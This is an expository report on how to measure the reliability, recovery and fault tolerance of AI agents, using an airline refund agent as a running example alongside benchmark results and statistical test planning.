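Overall reliability and accuracy are closely correlated across the 15 agents (about 0.92), more so than talk of a reliability gap suggests. Accuracy alone therefore predicts the overall reliability score fairly well among these agents. An agent with ten percentage points more accuracy scores about 0.026 higher on reliability, on average.

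Much of the correlation, however, comes from how predictability is scored. Accuracy correlates at about 0.93 with predictability, but only at 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Predictability is the Brier-based score, and an agent that claims to be certain of success on every run gets a score equal to its accuracy. The three most accurate agents, at 79% to 80%, score 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored 0.83 or 0.84 by stating their average success rate every time. Their high predictability therefore comes mostly from succeeding often, and is poor evidence that they can predict when they will fail.

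Two agents with similar accuracy differ in ways the overall figures don't show. One completes 50.3% of tasks and has a rewording score of 0.96, so it would complete about 48% after rewording. The other completes 52.8% but has a rewording score of only 0.76, so it would complete about 40%. However, the first agent scores lower on outcome consistency, at 0.55 against 0.73. An airline whose customers write in their own words might therefore prefer the first agent, while one whose customers pick requests from a menu might prefer the second.

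The most direct test of the objection is whether newer models are more reliable than the ones they replace. Princeton researchers added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the final version of their study. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so the results may not hold for later models or better harnesses.

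Results on Humanity's First Exam are more encouraging. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months. Some of that progress may come from how the designers chose the questions. They selected the original questions in May and June 2026 because models available at the time had failed them. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so even the same models would probably do better on a second attempt. The best score in November was still well short of perfect on questions that most people find easy.

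The airline would need a separate measure of consistency unless the agent's accuracy were very high. To be sure that the agent would pass 99% of refund tasks on all three of three independent runs, whatever the pattern of failures, the airline would need one that passes about 99.7% of single runs.

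## Measuring recovery from a disturbance

A pass rate measures only how runs end, even if the task is repeated many times. Suppose two versions of the refund agent each face 100 payment timeouts and pass 80 of the runs. One version reads the ledger and confirms the payment within a minute. The other looks up the booking forty times, restarts the conversation and confirms the payment 15 minutes later. The failed runs can differ too, since the agent may never find out what happened to the money, or may confirm the payment and then make an unrelated mistake. To measure recovery, researchers have to track performance during the run.

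### The performance curve

Earthquake engineers had a similar problem. Crews eventually repair most damaged power and water networks, so the final state reveals little about how much people lost in the meantime. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced a measure of service quality over time, Q(t), as *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) recounts. The curve drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs as repairs proceed. The loss of resilience is the area of the dip:

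loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from the start of the disturbance to full recovery

Here Q(t) is a percentage of normal service, so with time in minutes the loss is in point-minutes. Suppose one system falls from 100 to 40 and climbs steadily back over 10 minutes. Its loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 10, or 300 point-minutes. Another system falls from 100 to 70 and stays there. Over the same 10 minutes it loses 30 × 10, also 300 point-minutes, but only the first system has recovered.

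The formula covers the time until full recovery, which the second system never reaches. A benchmark has to stop measuring at some point, and the designer's choice of when to stop can determine which system looks better.

| Length of window | Loss of the first system | Loss of the second system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 225 | 150 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 300 |
| 20 minutes | 300 | 600 |

*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) describes a version that divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the curve expected without a disturbance. By this measure, both systems score 0.70 over 10 minutes. This version is useful when normal performance changes during the day. For example, if customers request fewer refunds at night, comparing night with noon would make the quiet hours look like damage.

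### What to report

The same area can describe very different events, so a benchmark should report the parts separately. The table shows them for the two systems over 10 minutes and gives possible equivalents for a refund agent after an outage.

| Quantity | First system | Second system | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 60 points | 30 points | How far the rate of settled requests falls |
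| Time to return to 90% of normal | 8 minutes 20 seconds | Not within the window | Minutes until the agent settles requests at 90% of its usual rate |
| Lasting loss | None | 30 points | Requests still unsettled, or records still wrong, at the end |
| Cost | Absent from the curve | Absent from the curve | Extra tool calls, model fees and clerks' time |
| Harm meanwhile | Absent from the curve | Absent from the curve | Duplicate payments and false statements to customers |

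The 90% threshold follows *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), which applies the performance curve to people whose AI adviser becomes less accurate. Liu defines recovery as the earliest sustained return to a fixed fraction of earlier performance. It must be sustained because performance can cross the threshold once by luck. Liu also asks researchers to state which function they are protecting, how they measured its normal level, what disturbance they applied and how long they watched, because a resilience score is meaningless without these details.

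Average recovery times can mislead when some runs never recover. Suppose one refund agent recovers in six runs out of ten, taking a minute on average, and another recovers in all ten, taking two minutes. If the designer averages only the successful recoveries, the first agent looks better. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) gives a system zero for resilience if recovery takes longer than the mission. *Network resilience* (2020) describes another definition of resilience, as the probability that both the loss and the recovery time stay within set limits. The airline could report the share of runs in which the agent confirms exactly one refund within five minutes of the timeout.

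That share is also less likely to mislead than an average curve. If half the runs recover fully after two minutes and the other half stay at zero, the average curve rises to 50% and levels off, although no run behaved that way. Curves from several kinds of disturbance are better evidence of a system's general capacity than a single curve, as *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues.

The efficiency of a recovery needs a separate scale. Zhu and colleagues, whose tests of announced and silent faults appeared earlier, compare the number of tool calls an agent made with the fewest that would have sufficed. Their metric, recovery cost, is 0 for the most efficient recovery and rises towards 1 as the agent wastes more calls. A failed recovery scores 1, so an agent cannot get a low score by giving up early.

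### What counts as performance for an agent

Unlike a power network, which delivers electricity continuously, an agent handling one refund has no output that falls and rises. The benchmark designer must therefore choose what to plot, and each choice distorts the result differently.

One option is to plot the number of completed subgoals over time. Suppose the refund agent normally finds the booking, gets the customer's agreement, cancels the trip, confirms the payment and tells the customer, completing one subgoal a minute. After a timeout, a careful agent waits and checks the ledger, so it completes each of the last two subgoals three minutes late. The area between its curve and the normal one is 3 + 3, or 6 subgoal-minutes.

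The area is the sum of the delays. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) makes the same point for power networks, but weights the delay for each part of the network by the harm it does to that part. The designer of a refund task could likewise give the payment more weight than the closing message.

However, counting subgoals can reward a dangerous shortcut. An agent that pays again immediately after the timeout might finish the last two subgoals only one minute late. It loses 2 subgoal-minutes, so it appears to recover better than the careful agent even though the customer has received $480. Counting subgoals also penalises agents that take a valid route the designer did not list. The count never falls unless the designer removes credit when an agent undoes its own work.

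A queue of requests is closer to the engineers' original idea. Suppose ten refund requests arrive each minute, the agent can settle up to 15, and the payment service fails for six minutes. Sixty customers are then waiting. When the service returns, the queue shrinks by five a minute and takes another 12 minutes to clear.

The agent recovers at minute 6 if performance means requests settled per minute, but at minute 18 if it means the length of the queue. The total waiting time is ½ × 18 × 60, or 540 minutes, an average of three minutes for each of the 180 customers who wrote in during those 18 minutes. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) similarly plots the quality of the service people receive instead of the condition of the equipment.

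The rate of settled requests can also understate the loss, because the agent works at 150% of its normal rate while it clears the queue. If the designer lets this surplus offset the earlier shortfall, the measured loss is zero once the agent has settled every request. Liu's formula avoids this by counting only the periods below normal. Queue length can mislead too, because an agent can shorten the queue by handing every case to a clerk or by closing requests without paying.

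For tasks that pass or fail, the designer can plot the pass rate over successive blocks of requests. Short blocks are noisy, but long ones can hide a quick recovery. A recovery score that divides by the normal pass rate is unstable when that rate is very low. For this reason, Liu's individual scores for chess players excluded anyone whose performance before the disturbance was below 30%.

Systems are also hard to compare because they may perform differently even without a disturbance. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, which compares groups of people with groups of language-model agents, measures every group against one shared baseline. Unlike the robustness ratio, this method does not favour agents that perform poorly to begin with, but its score also reflects general ability.

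### Recovery in simulated household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, a study from August 2026, measures recovery by how much extra work it takes. The researchers tested ten methods of controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects. They disturbed the physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of the instructions.

Recovery cost is one measure of rebound. The calculation starts at the first step where a robot departs from the normal course of the task and ends at the first step where it returns to an acceptable one. For each step between, it measures how far the robot exceeds the normal level of planning, physical effort, and risk or lost progress. It combines these excesses, gives longer steps more weight, and divides the total by the work that remained when the trouble began. The same detour therefore produces a higher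 recovery cost near the end of a task.

The second measure, stability, is how much the robot's progress fluctuates when an instruction or its conditions change slightly. The researchers use the largest fluctuation they find, so a lower figure is better. The figure depends partly on a language model that judges each robot's progress.

Stress capacity is the most severe disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a method can take while still performing acceptably. Acceptable performance is judged by comparing five quantities with minimum standards: progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. The measure averages the worst few results instead of requiring all five to meet their standards, so a better result elsewhere can offset a shortfall in safety.

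The researchers validated these measures by checking that disturbances changed them. Average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in clean runs to 36.3 in disturbed ones. Reworded instructions made the robots less stable. As the disturbances became more severe, the robots' margin above the minimum standards shrank and recovery cost rose, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

This is good evidence that the measures detect disturbances, but weaker evidence that they capture separate abilities, because stress capacity is calculated partly from recovery cost and the two were therefore likely to change together. The study used only simulated homes and leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

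The table shows six of the ten methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and the baseline is the study's reference method.

| Method | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
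| Baseline | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high, a difference that a pass rate would not show. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of the ten methods, InnerMono was the most stable, and CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, though its lead over the baseline was within the study's reported margins of error. The baseline came second on both stability and stress capacity, so many of the more elaborate methods were less resilient on those measures.

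Recovery efficiency needs to be reported alongside success rate, because an efficient recovery is less impressive if the method often fails to finish. ReAct, for example, completed only 38.5% of tasks, and the formula has no natural value for a robot that never returns to an acceptable course.

No method led on every measure, partly because persistence raises recovery cost. The researchers modified the control software in three ways, each meant to improve one quality. When the software detected stalled robots and pushed them to act or stop, completion under stress rose from 83.3% to 91.7%, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. Adding hints about how to recover lowered recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but completion under stress fell from 88.7% to 81.9%.

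The third change gave the planner a running record of what it had already done. Fluctuation between steps fell by 20%, but the main stability measure improved by only 0.24%, and completion under stress fell from 90.3% to 75.0%. The unmodified system's recovery cost ranged from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three experiments, so the size of each trade-off may depend heavily on which runs the researchers used.

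A buyer must therefore decide which quality matters most. A robot working near people may need stability, whereas one working alone in a damaged building may need stress capacity. The refund agent usually has time to spare, so the airline might accept a high recovery cost in exchange for fewer duplicate payments.

### Resuming a call and restoring lost state

Some recoveries depend on information the agent no longer has. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of interruption that both look like a job that stopped before it finished.

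In the first case, the connection drops while a tool is working, but the tool continues the job. The agent needs a way to check on the job and reconnect to it, such as a job number. In the second case, the program running the agent loses its working memory, so the agent can recover the job number only if another system saved it.

For the refund agent, the first interruption might be a network failure during a slow payment. The agent reconnects, gives the payment number and learns that the money has gone out. The second might be a harness crash. When the harness restarts, it needs a stored record of the payment number, or the agent may start the refund again.

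Wang tested each remedy by removing it and keeping everything else the same, including the task, the fault and the model. Across 72 matched pairs of runs with dropped connections, agents always recovered if they could resume a call and never did if they could not. Saved state made the same difference in another 72 pairs with lost memory. Both results held for all three models tested (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol).

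The difference was 100 percentage points partly because Wang designed the tasks so that recovery depended on the missing function. The results show that each function determines whether a system recovers from the fault it handles. They do not measure how much an airline would gain, because that depends on how often connections drop and harnesses crash. Most of the tests also used artificial services.

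### Whether the score belongs to the model

In those two tests, the recovery score depends almost entirely on the surrounding software, because even a better model cannot recall a payment number that no part of the system has kept. Wang argues more generally that when two situations look identical to the agent but require different actions, reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice, so the software must either show the agent which situation it is in or make the same action safe in both.

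Other results depended on the model. Wang injected false tool reports, which showed success after an action had failed or failure after it had succeeded. Giving agents a way to verify the outcome reduced the rate of incorrect final statements by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek and 35 for Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve because it was already cautious enough to avoid these mistakes. In this test, a model's caution and a verification tool could partly substitute for each other.

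In an extreme case, the model does almost nothing during a recovery. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes software that keeps a map of the tools and the cost of each route through them. When a tool fails, the software removes it from the map and calculates the lowest-cost remaining route. It calls the model only if no route is left or it detects a risk, such as an unusually large refund.

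Bholani compared this routing software with ReAct, which consults the model at every step, in 19 simulated scenarios. Both handled all 19 correctly, but the routing software called the model nine times and ReAct 123 times. A fixed workflow with prepared alternatives handled 16. It failed silently in the other three, where several tools broke at once. In one of these, the customer received a refund but no notice, because email and text messaging were both down.

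Bholani's test used a simulated model and simulated tools, and the tools never returned wrong data. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that software can handle clear outages when someone has already mapped the alternatives. This approach would not help with a fault that no monitor detects.

The household-robot researchers also concluded that resilience is a property of the whole system. They tested three language models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. Stronger models completed more tasks, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses was similar across all three. Because the models were so close in size, this comparison is a limited test of the conclusion.

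A designer can measure how much recovery depends on the model and how much on the harness by testing two models, each in a plain harness and in one with recovery functions. If both models recover from 10% of interruptions in the plain harness and 95% in the other, the airline should invest in the harness. If one model recovers from 70% in the plain harness, part of the recovery is due to that model. The payment service must stay the same in all four tests, because a service that accepts idempotency keys can prevent duplicate payments whatever the model does.

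### Testing whether an agent adapts

A benchmark tests adaptation if it can show that an agent handles a second disturbance better because of the first. Many measures described as tests of adaptation cover something narrower. In Lassiter and Bent's survey, "learning and adaptation" includes cost, planning, reliability, and noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. An agent can do well on all of these within one task and repeat the same mistake on the next.

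Adapting between tasks also requires some form of memory, which *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* gives its agents. Groups of people or GPT-4 agents harvest apples that grow back only if the players leave some on the tree. One player is a bot that takes too many throughout. The environment also removes apples at random, one to three times in each scenario. After each of nine scenarios, the language-model agents answer 20 questions about what happened and keep the useful lessons for the next one.

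Human groups' resilience scores stayed high throughout. Scores for agents that could not communicate fell sharply as the scenarios became harder, and the paper concludes that these agents did not use their experience to stay robust. Agents that could send messages scored higher than these, but lower than the human groups.

The experiment cannot isolate adaptation, though, because the scenarios became harder in a fixed order. An agent could learn something from each one and still score lower on the next. The human groups might have adapted, or they might have been good at the game from the start. To separate these explanations, some groups would have to face the hardest scenario first.

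Liu's analysis of chess players has a similar limit. When the AI's advice became worse, the players' performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered. This shows people adjusting to one lasting disturbance over ten trials, but not whether they would cope better with another.

A direct test needs a comparison group that is exposed to only the second disturbance. Suppose the refund agent handles two requests in a row and keeps its notes between them. The numbers in this example are invented.

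| Group | First request | Second request | Correct response to the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Payment timeout | Payment timeout | 80% |
| Inexperienced | No fault | Payment timeout | 60% |
| Experienced, no second fault | Payment timeout | No fault | 85% |
| Inexperienced, no second fault | No fault | No fault | 95% |

The first two groups face the same second request, so the difference of 20 percentage points is evidence that the first timeout helped. Comparing the agent's first and second responses would give weaker evidence, because the second request might be easier. Comparing the last two groups shows that the agent does worse on ordinary requests after one timeout, perhaps because it now hands over cases that it could settle.

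The designer can then repeat the test with the notes deleted. If the improvement disappears, it came from the notes and not from something else in the first conversation. The designer can also change the second fault to test how broadly the agent applies what it learned. An agent that has learned only to check the ledger after a payment timeout may still send a cancellation twice when the booking system fails to reply.

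## Deciding how many runs are needed and comparing systems

In the adaptation example, the experienced group responded correctly 20 percentage points more often than the inexperienced one. With only ten runs per group, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would also be 20 points, so chance alone could easily explain the result. With 200 runs per group, the standard error would be 4.5 points. The number of runs a test needs depends on how rare the failure is, how small a difference matters, and whether the runs use different tasks.

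### Bounds from runs without a failure

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount with probability p on each request, independently of the others. The chance that n runs contain no wrong payment is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, n runs would produce at least one failure with more than 95% probability. So 300 runs without a wrong payment support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%, the airline's target.

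Smaller tests easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which attributes the rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that 313 trials have a 73% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Bounding a failure rate at one in a billion would take about three billion runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

Each failure raises the number of runs needed to support the same claim.

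| Wrong payments seen | Runs needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

### What fault injection saves

Suppose a payment reply goes missing once in 500 requests, and the agent mishandles 20% of these cases. Ordinary sampling then meets the failure once in 2,500 requests. If the designer injects the fault into 100 runs instead, the standard error of the 20% is

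√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The estimated rate across all requests is 0.2 / 500, or 0.04%. Ordinary sampling would need about 62,500 requests to estimate that rate equally well in relative terms, because, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains, the number of runs required grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

The saving depends on knowing how often the fault occurs, which injected runs do not measure. If replies actually go missing once in 100 requests, the failure rate estimated from the same 100 runs is 0.2%. The airline has to take the frequency from deployment data, such as the payment service's logs. One day's log of 10,000 refunds might contain 20 lost replies. The relative error in the frequency would then be about 22%, similar to the 20% from the injected runs. Ten days of logs would reduce the error in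 the frequency to 7%, provided that the faults occur independently rather than in a few outages. More injected runs would then improve the estimated failure rate more than longer logs would.

*TreeFI* (2026) applies the same weighting by frequency to hardware faults in neural networks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the importance sampling described earlier by using an algorithm to search for failure-prone cases. This method works only if every kind of case that can fail has some chance of being selected.

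Bug reports are a poor substitute for operating data. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools, and 91.3% of the faults in the mix were permanent. The paper calls this mix a stress profile because people tend to report faults that persist and are easy to reproduce. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, and excluding these runs raised the average loss of quality from 60% to 67%.

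Injected runs also start from conditions the designer prepared. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), estimates built from prepared states can fail when a deployed system reaches different ones, or when several attempts share a hidden cause. A system may handle a lost reply more easily in a quiet simulated conversation than during a real outage with an impatient customer.

### Pairing clean and disturbed runs

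To measure the effect of a disturbance, a designer should run the same tasks with and without it. Hard tasks lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of task difficulty. Suppose the refund agent attempts 100 tasks once in each condition.

| | Passes with a lost reply | Fails with a lost reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the clean condition | 68 | 12 |
| Fails in the clean condition | 2 | 18 |

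The pass rate falls from 80% to 70%. If the two conditions had used different tasks, the standard error of this drop would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 6.1 percentage points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point drop, would run from −2 to 22 points, so it would include zero.

A paired analysis uses the difference on each task, which is 1 for twelve tasks, −1 for two and 0 for the rest. The standard error is then √((0.14 − 0.10²) / 100), or 3.6 points. The interval is now 3 to 17 points, so the same 200 runs give good evidence that the lost reply hurts performance.

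Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two systems answer the same questions, and gives a formula for the number of independent tasks needed:

n = 7.85 × v / d²

Here d is the smallest difference that matters and v is the variance of the per-task differences. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With v = 1/9, Miller's illustrative value, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 tasks.

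Iannillo and colleagues paired their runs by task and random seed. They crossed 25 tasks and three seeds with two model sizes, three agent frameworks and three conditions, for 1,350 runs. In one condition the injection software passed every call through unchanged, which let them check that the software itself did no damage. Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

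Such a large effect is clear even with 25 tasks, but the difference between model sizes is not. The larger model completed 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. The interval for the difference, from −0.2 to 9.3 points, includes zero, so this result does not establish that the larger model performs worse under faults.

### Repeated runs and new tasks

Many runs can come from only a few situations. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compared a protected agent runtime with three simpler versions under the same crashes and repeated requests. In 200 matched cases, each simpler version repeated 117 actions and the protected one repeated none. If the 200 cases were independent, the upper bound on the protected version's rate of repeated actions would be 1.5%. But the whole study replayed only 42 distinct actions proposed by models, and counting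 each of those once raises the bound to about 7%. Xu checked the results by resampling whole proposals.

Suppose the steady version of the refund agent, which always passes or always fails a given task, attempts 20 tasks 50 times each and passes 16 of them every time. Its pass rate is 80%, and treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But the airline has tested only 20 kinds of request, so the standard error for new requests is about 9 points. Running the same tasks another 50 times would not reduce that error.

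If the airline cares only about those 20 tasks, the result is exact, because this version never varies. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy needs wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

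*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty for both a fixed set of problems and new problems, using 16 models, 99 programming problems, two prompts and five runs of each combination. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of problems. Pooling the runs made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. For a typical model, 495 pooled runs gave about as much information about new problems as 125 independent runs would. When the intervals were calculated by problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

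For a paired test of a disturbance, the calculation by task has four steps:

1. Average the runs of each task, separately for the clean and disturbed conditions.
2. Subtract the disturbed average from the clean one to get a single difference per task.
3. Average the differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.

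If several tasks are versions of one refund request, the designer should treat them as one unit. Grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error in one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions about each passage. With few tasks, the designer can instead redraw whole tasks at random thousands of times and see how much the average changes. If every run passes, both methods give an interval of zero width, so the designer should use 3/n as the upper bound on the failure rate, where n is the number of tasks.

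Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals for new problems by only 14% for the median model in the programming study. Repetition helps more when two systems attempt the same tasks, because pairing their results removes much of the variation in difficulty and leaves mostly run-to-run noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

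That noise is large enough to be mistaken for progress. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. When the same agent attempted the full benchmark ten times, its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be luck.

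### ShellBench's models, harnesses and costs

ShellBench compares 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, using 100 tasks. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairs. Each pair attempted every task three times at each effort level, for a total of 53,100 runs. Some tasks contain stale or conflicting records but have no matched version without them, so the scores measure everyday performance in untidy conditions rather than how much a disturbance lowers performance.

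Model averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Across the 11 models that ran in every harness, harness averages ranged only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, but some individual models' scores shifted widely between harnesses. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code, 9.2 points below its average, and 56.0% in a harness called Pi. GPT-6.1 Sol fell 8.2 points below its average in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly above its average there.

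The two large drops probably have different causes. Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs and so failed every criterion in them. In its other runs, it passed about 47% of the criteria, almost the same as its average across harnesses. GPT-6.1 Sol left no files in only 1.0% of its runs, so its lower score needs another explanation. An airline choosing a model should test it in the harness it plans to use, even though the harness averages are close.

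The top three models were GPT-6 Astra at 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. The 1.1-point gap between first and third is too small to rank them. Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. These rates imply that run-to-run variation alone gives the gap a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, if Sol's results vary as much as Astra's. The margin would be wider for new tasks. Detecting a 1.1-point difference would take about 7,200 tasks with Miller's illustrative variance.

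The ranking of the models also depends on the harness. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, and Sol scored slightly higher than Astra in OpenClaw. Raising the effort level from lowest to highest added 2.9 to 4.2 points to these three models' scores, more than the gap between them.

With so many combinations, some differences will look significant by chance. The 59 combinations form 1,711 pairs. If all the combinations performed equally well, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 86 false differences. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

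The leading models differ much more clearly in cost. Koc and colleagues estimated the average cost of a run from list prices, excluding grading.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per passed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |

Cost also depends on the harness. Astra cost $1.94 per run in OpenClaw and $0.60 in Pi, where it also scored higher. For refunds, though, the cost of mistakes may matter more than the cost of runs. Astra costs $0.91 more per run than Sol, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one additional $240 duplicate refund in every 264 requests. ShellBench's pass rates don't show whether it would prevent that many.

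### A test plan for the refund agent

The airline wants evidence that its agent pays the wrong total in fewer than one in 1,000 requests. Suppose that, in its logs, 0.2% of requests have a lost reply and 1% have a stale record. The airline draws 5,000 different requests at random from past traffic and rebuilds them as tasks. It then selects 300 of these at random and runs each one three times in each of three conditions: clean, with a lost reply and with a stale record. It runs the other 4,700 once each in the clean condition.

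| Condition | Share of requests | Tasks | Runs | Upper bound if no payment is wrong | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 5,000 | 5,600 | 0.082% | 0.0809% |
| Lost reply | 0.2% | 300 | 900 | 1.36% | 0.0027% |
| Stale record | 1.0% | 300 | 900 | 1.36% | 0.0136% |
| Total | 100% | 5,000 different requests | 7,400 | | 0.0972% |

In these bounds, n is the number of tasks, not runs. They use 4.1/n instead of 3/n because all three must hold at once, so each gets a third of the 5% chance of error. Most of the runs go to the clean condition because it covers nearly all requests. The faults are so rare that a rough bound on each is enough. But if stale records affected more than about 1.2% of requests, the total would exceed 0.1% and the airline would need more tasks.

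The 300 shared tasks also allow a paired comparison. With Miller's illustrative variances and three runs per condition, the airline could detect a drop of about 8 points in completed refunds. Comparing recovery actions can take more runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that identifying the best of several actions, when they differ by 5 to 10 points, would take hundreds or thousands of runs for each.

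At ShellBench's costs for the three leading models, 7,400 runs would cost about $1,400 to $8,100. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used a similar number of runs, 6,814, but it repeated 218 tasks many times, which suits comparing conditions better than bounding the rate of rare failures on new tasks.

The airline fixes the stopping rule before the first run:

- The disturbed runs come first, because they are the most likely to reveal a problem.
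- The test ends and the agent fails at the first wrong payment in the clean or stale-record condition, or when a third lost-reply task has one. Two such tasks would still leave the total just under 0.1%.
- The agent passes only after all 7,400 runs.
- If the test software breaks or the fault never occurs, a task from a reserve list replaces the affected one, and the airline reports how often this happened.

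Stopping a test early to reject an agent is safe, but extending it after a failure can help a bad agent pass. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends adding runs only while a successful result remains feasible. This saves money, but the usual bounds assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. For example, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the airline also lets it continue to 4,700 runs after one failure, and passes it if it doesn't fail again, its chance of passing rises to 7.7%.

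The strict rule can also reject good agents. An agent that pays wrongly once in 10,000 clean requests is ten times better than the target, yet has about a 40% chance of failing this test. If the airline repairs an agent after a failure, it should restart the test with new tasks and report the earlier attempt, since an unacceptable agent that takes the test five times has up to a 23% chance of passing at least once.

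Xu saved the analysis plan in the project's code repository before the runs began, and separately analysed a supplement designed after the first results. Xu acknowledges that a repository record is weaker than registration with an independent body. The airline could give a dated copy of its plan to an outside auditor before testing starts.

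## Checking that scores predict deployment and using them to decide

Passing all 7,400 runs in the airline's test plan would be weak evidence of how the refund agent will perform in deployment unless the simulated requests and faults resemble the real ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that inferring a model's expected errors from a benchmark score requires assumptions that connect the two. Researchers can test those assumptions by comparing scores with deployment results. They rarely do, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering.

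### Testing predictive validity

Suppose the airline has three versions of the refund agent. It runs each on the benchmark and writes down the failure rate it expects for each disturbance before deploying any of them. At first, each version handles 1% of requests, with a low spending limit. If no serious failure occurs, each version's share rises to 10% and then to a third. The airline assigns requests at random so that no version gets an easier mix of customers.

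The airline also needs a count of failures that does not rely on the agent's reports or customers' complaints. Clerks compare a random sample of finished cases with the ledger, the original booking and the messages to the customer. They also record how many requests encountered each disturbance, including those the agent handled correctly, because the failure rate is the number of failures divided by this total. If one payment in 500 loses its reply, each version will have about 200 lost replies in a month at full volume, few enough for the clerks to check them all.

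The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

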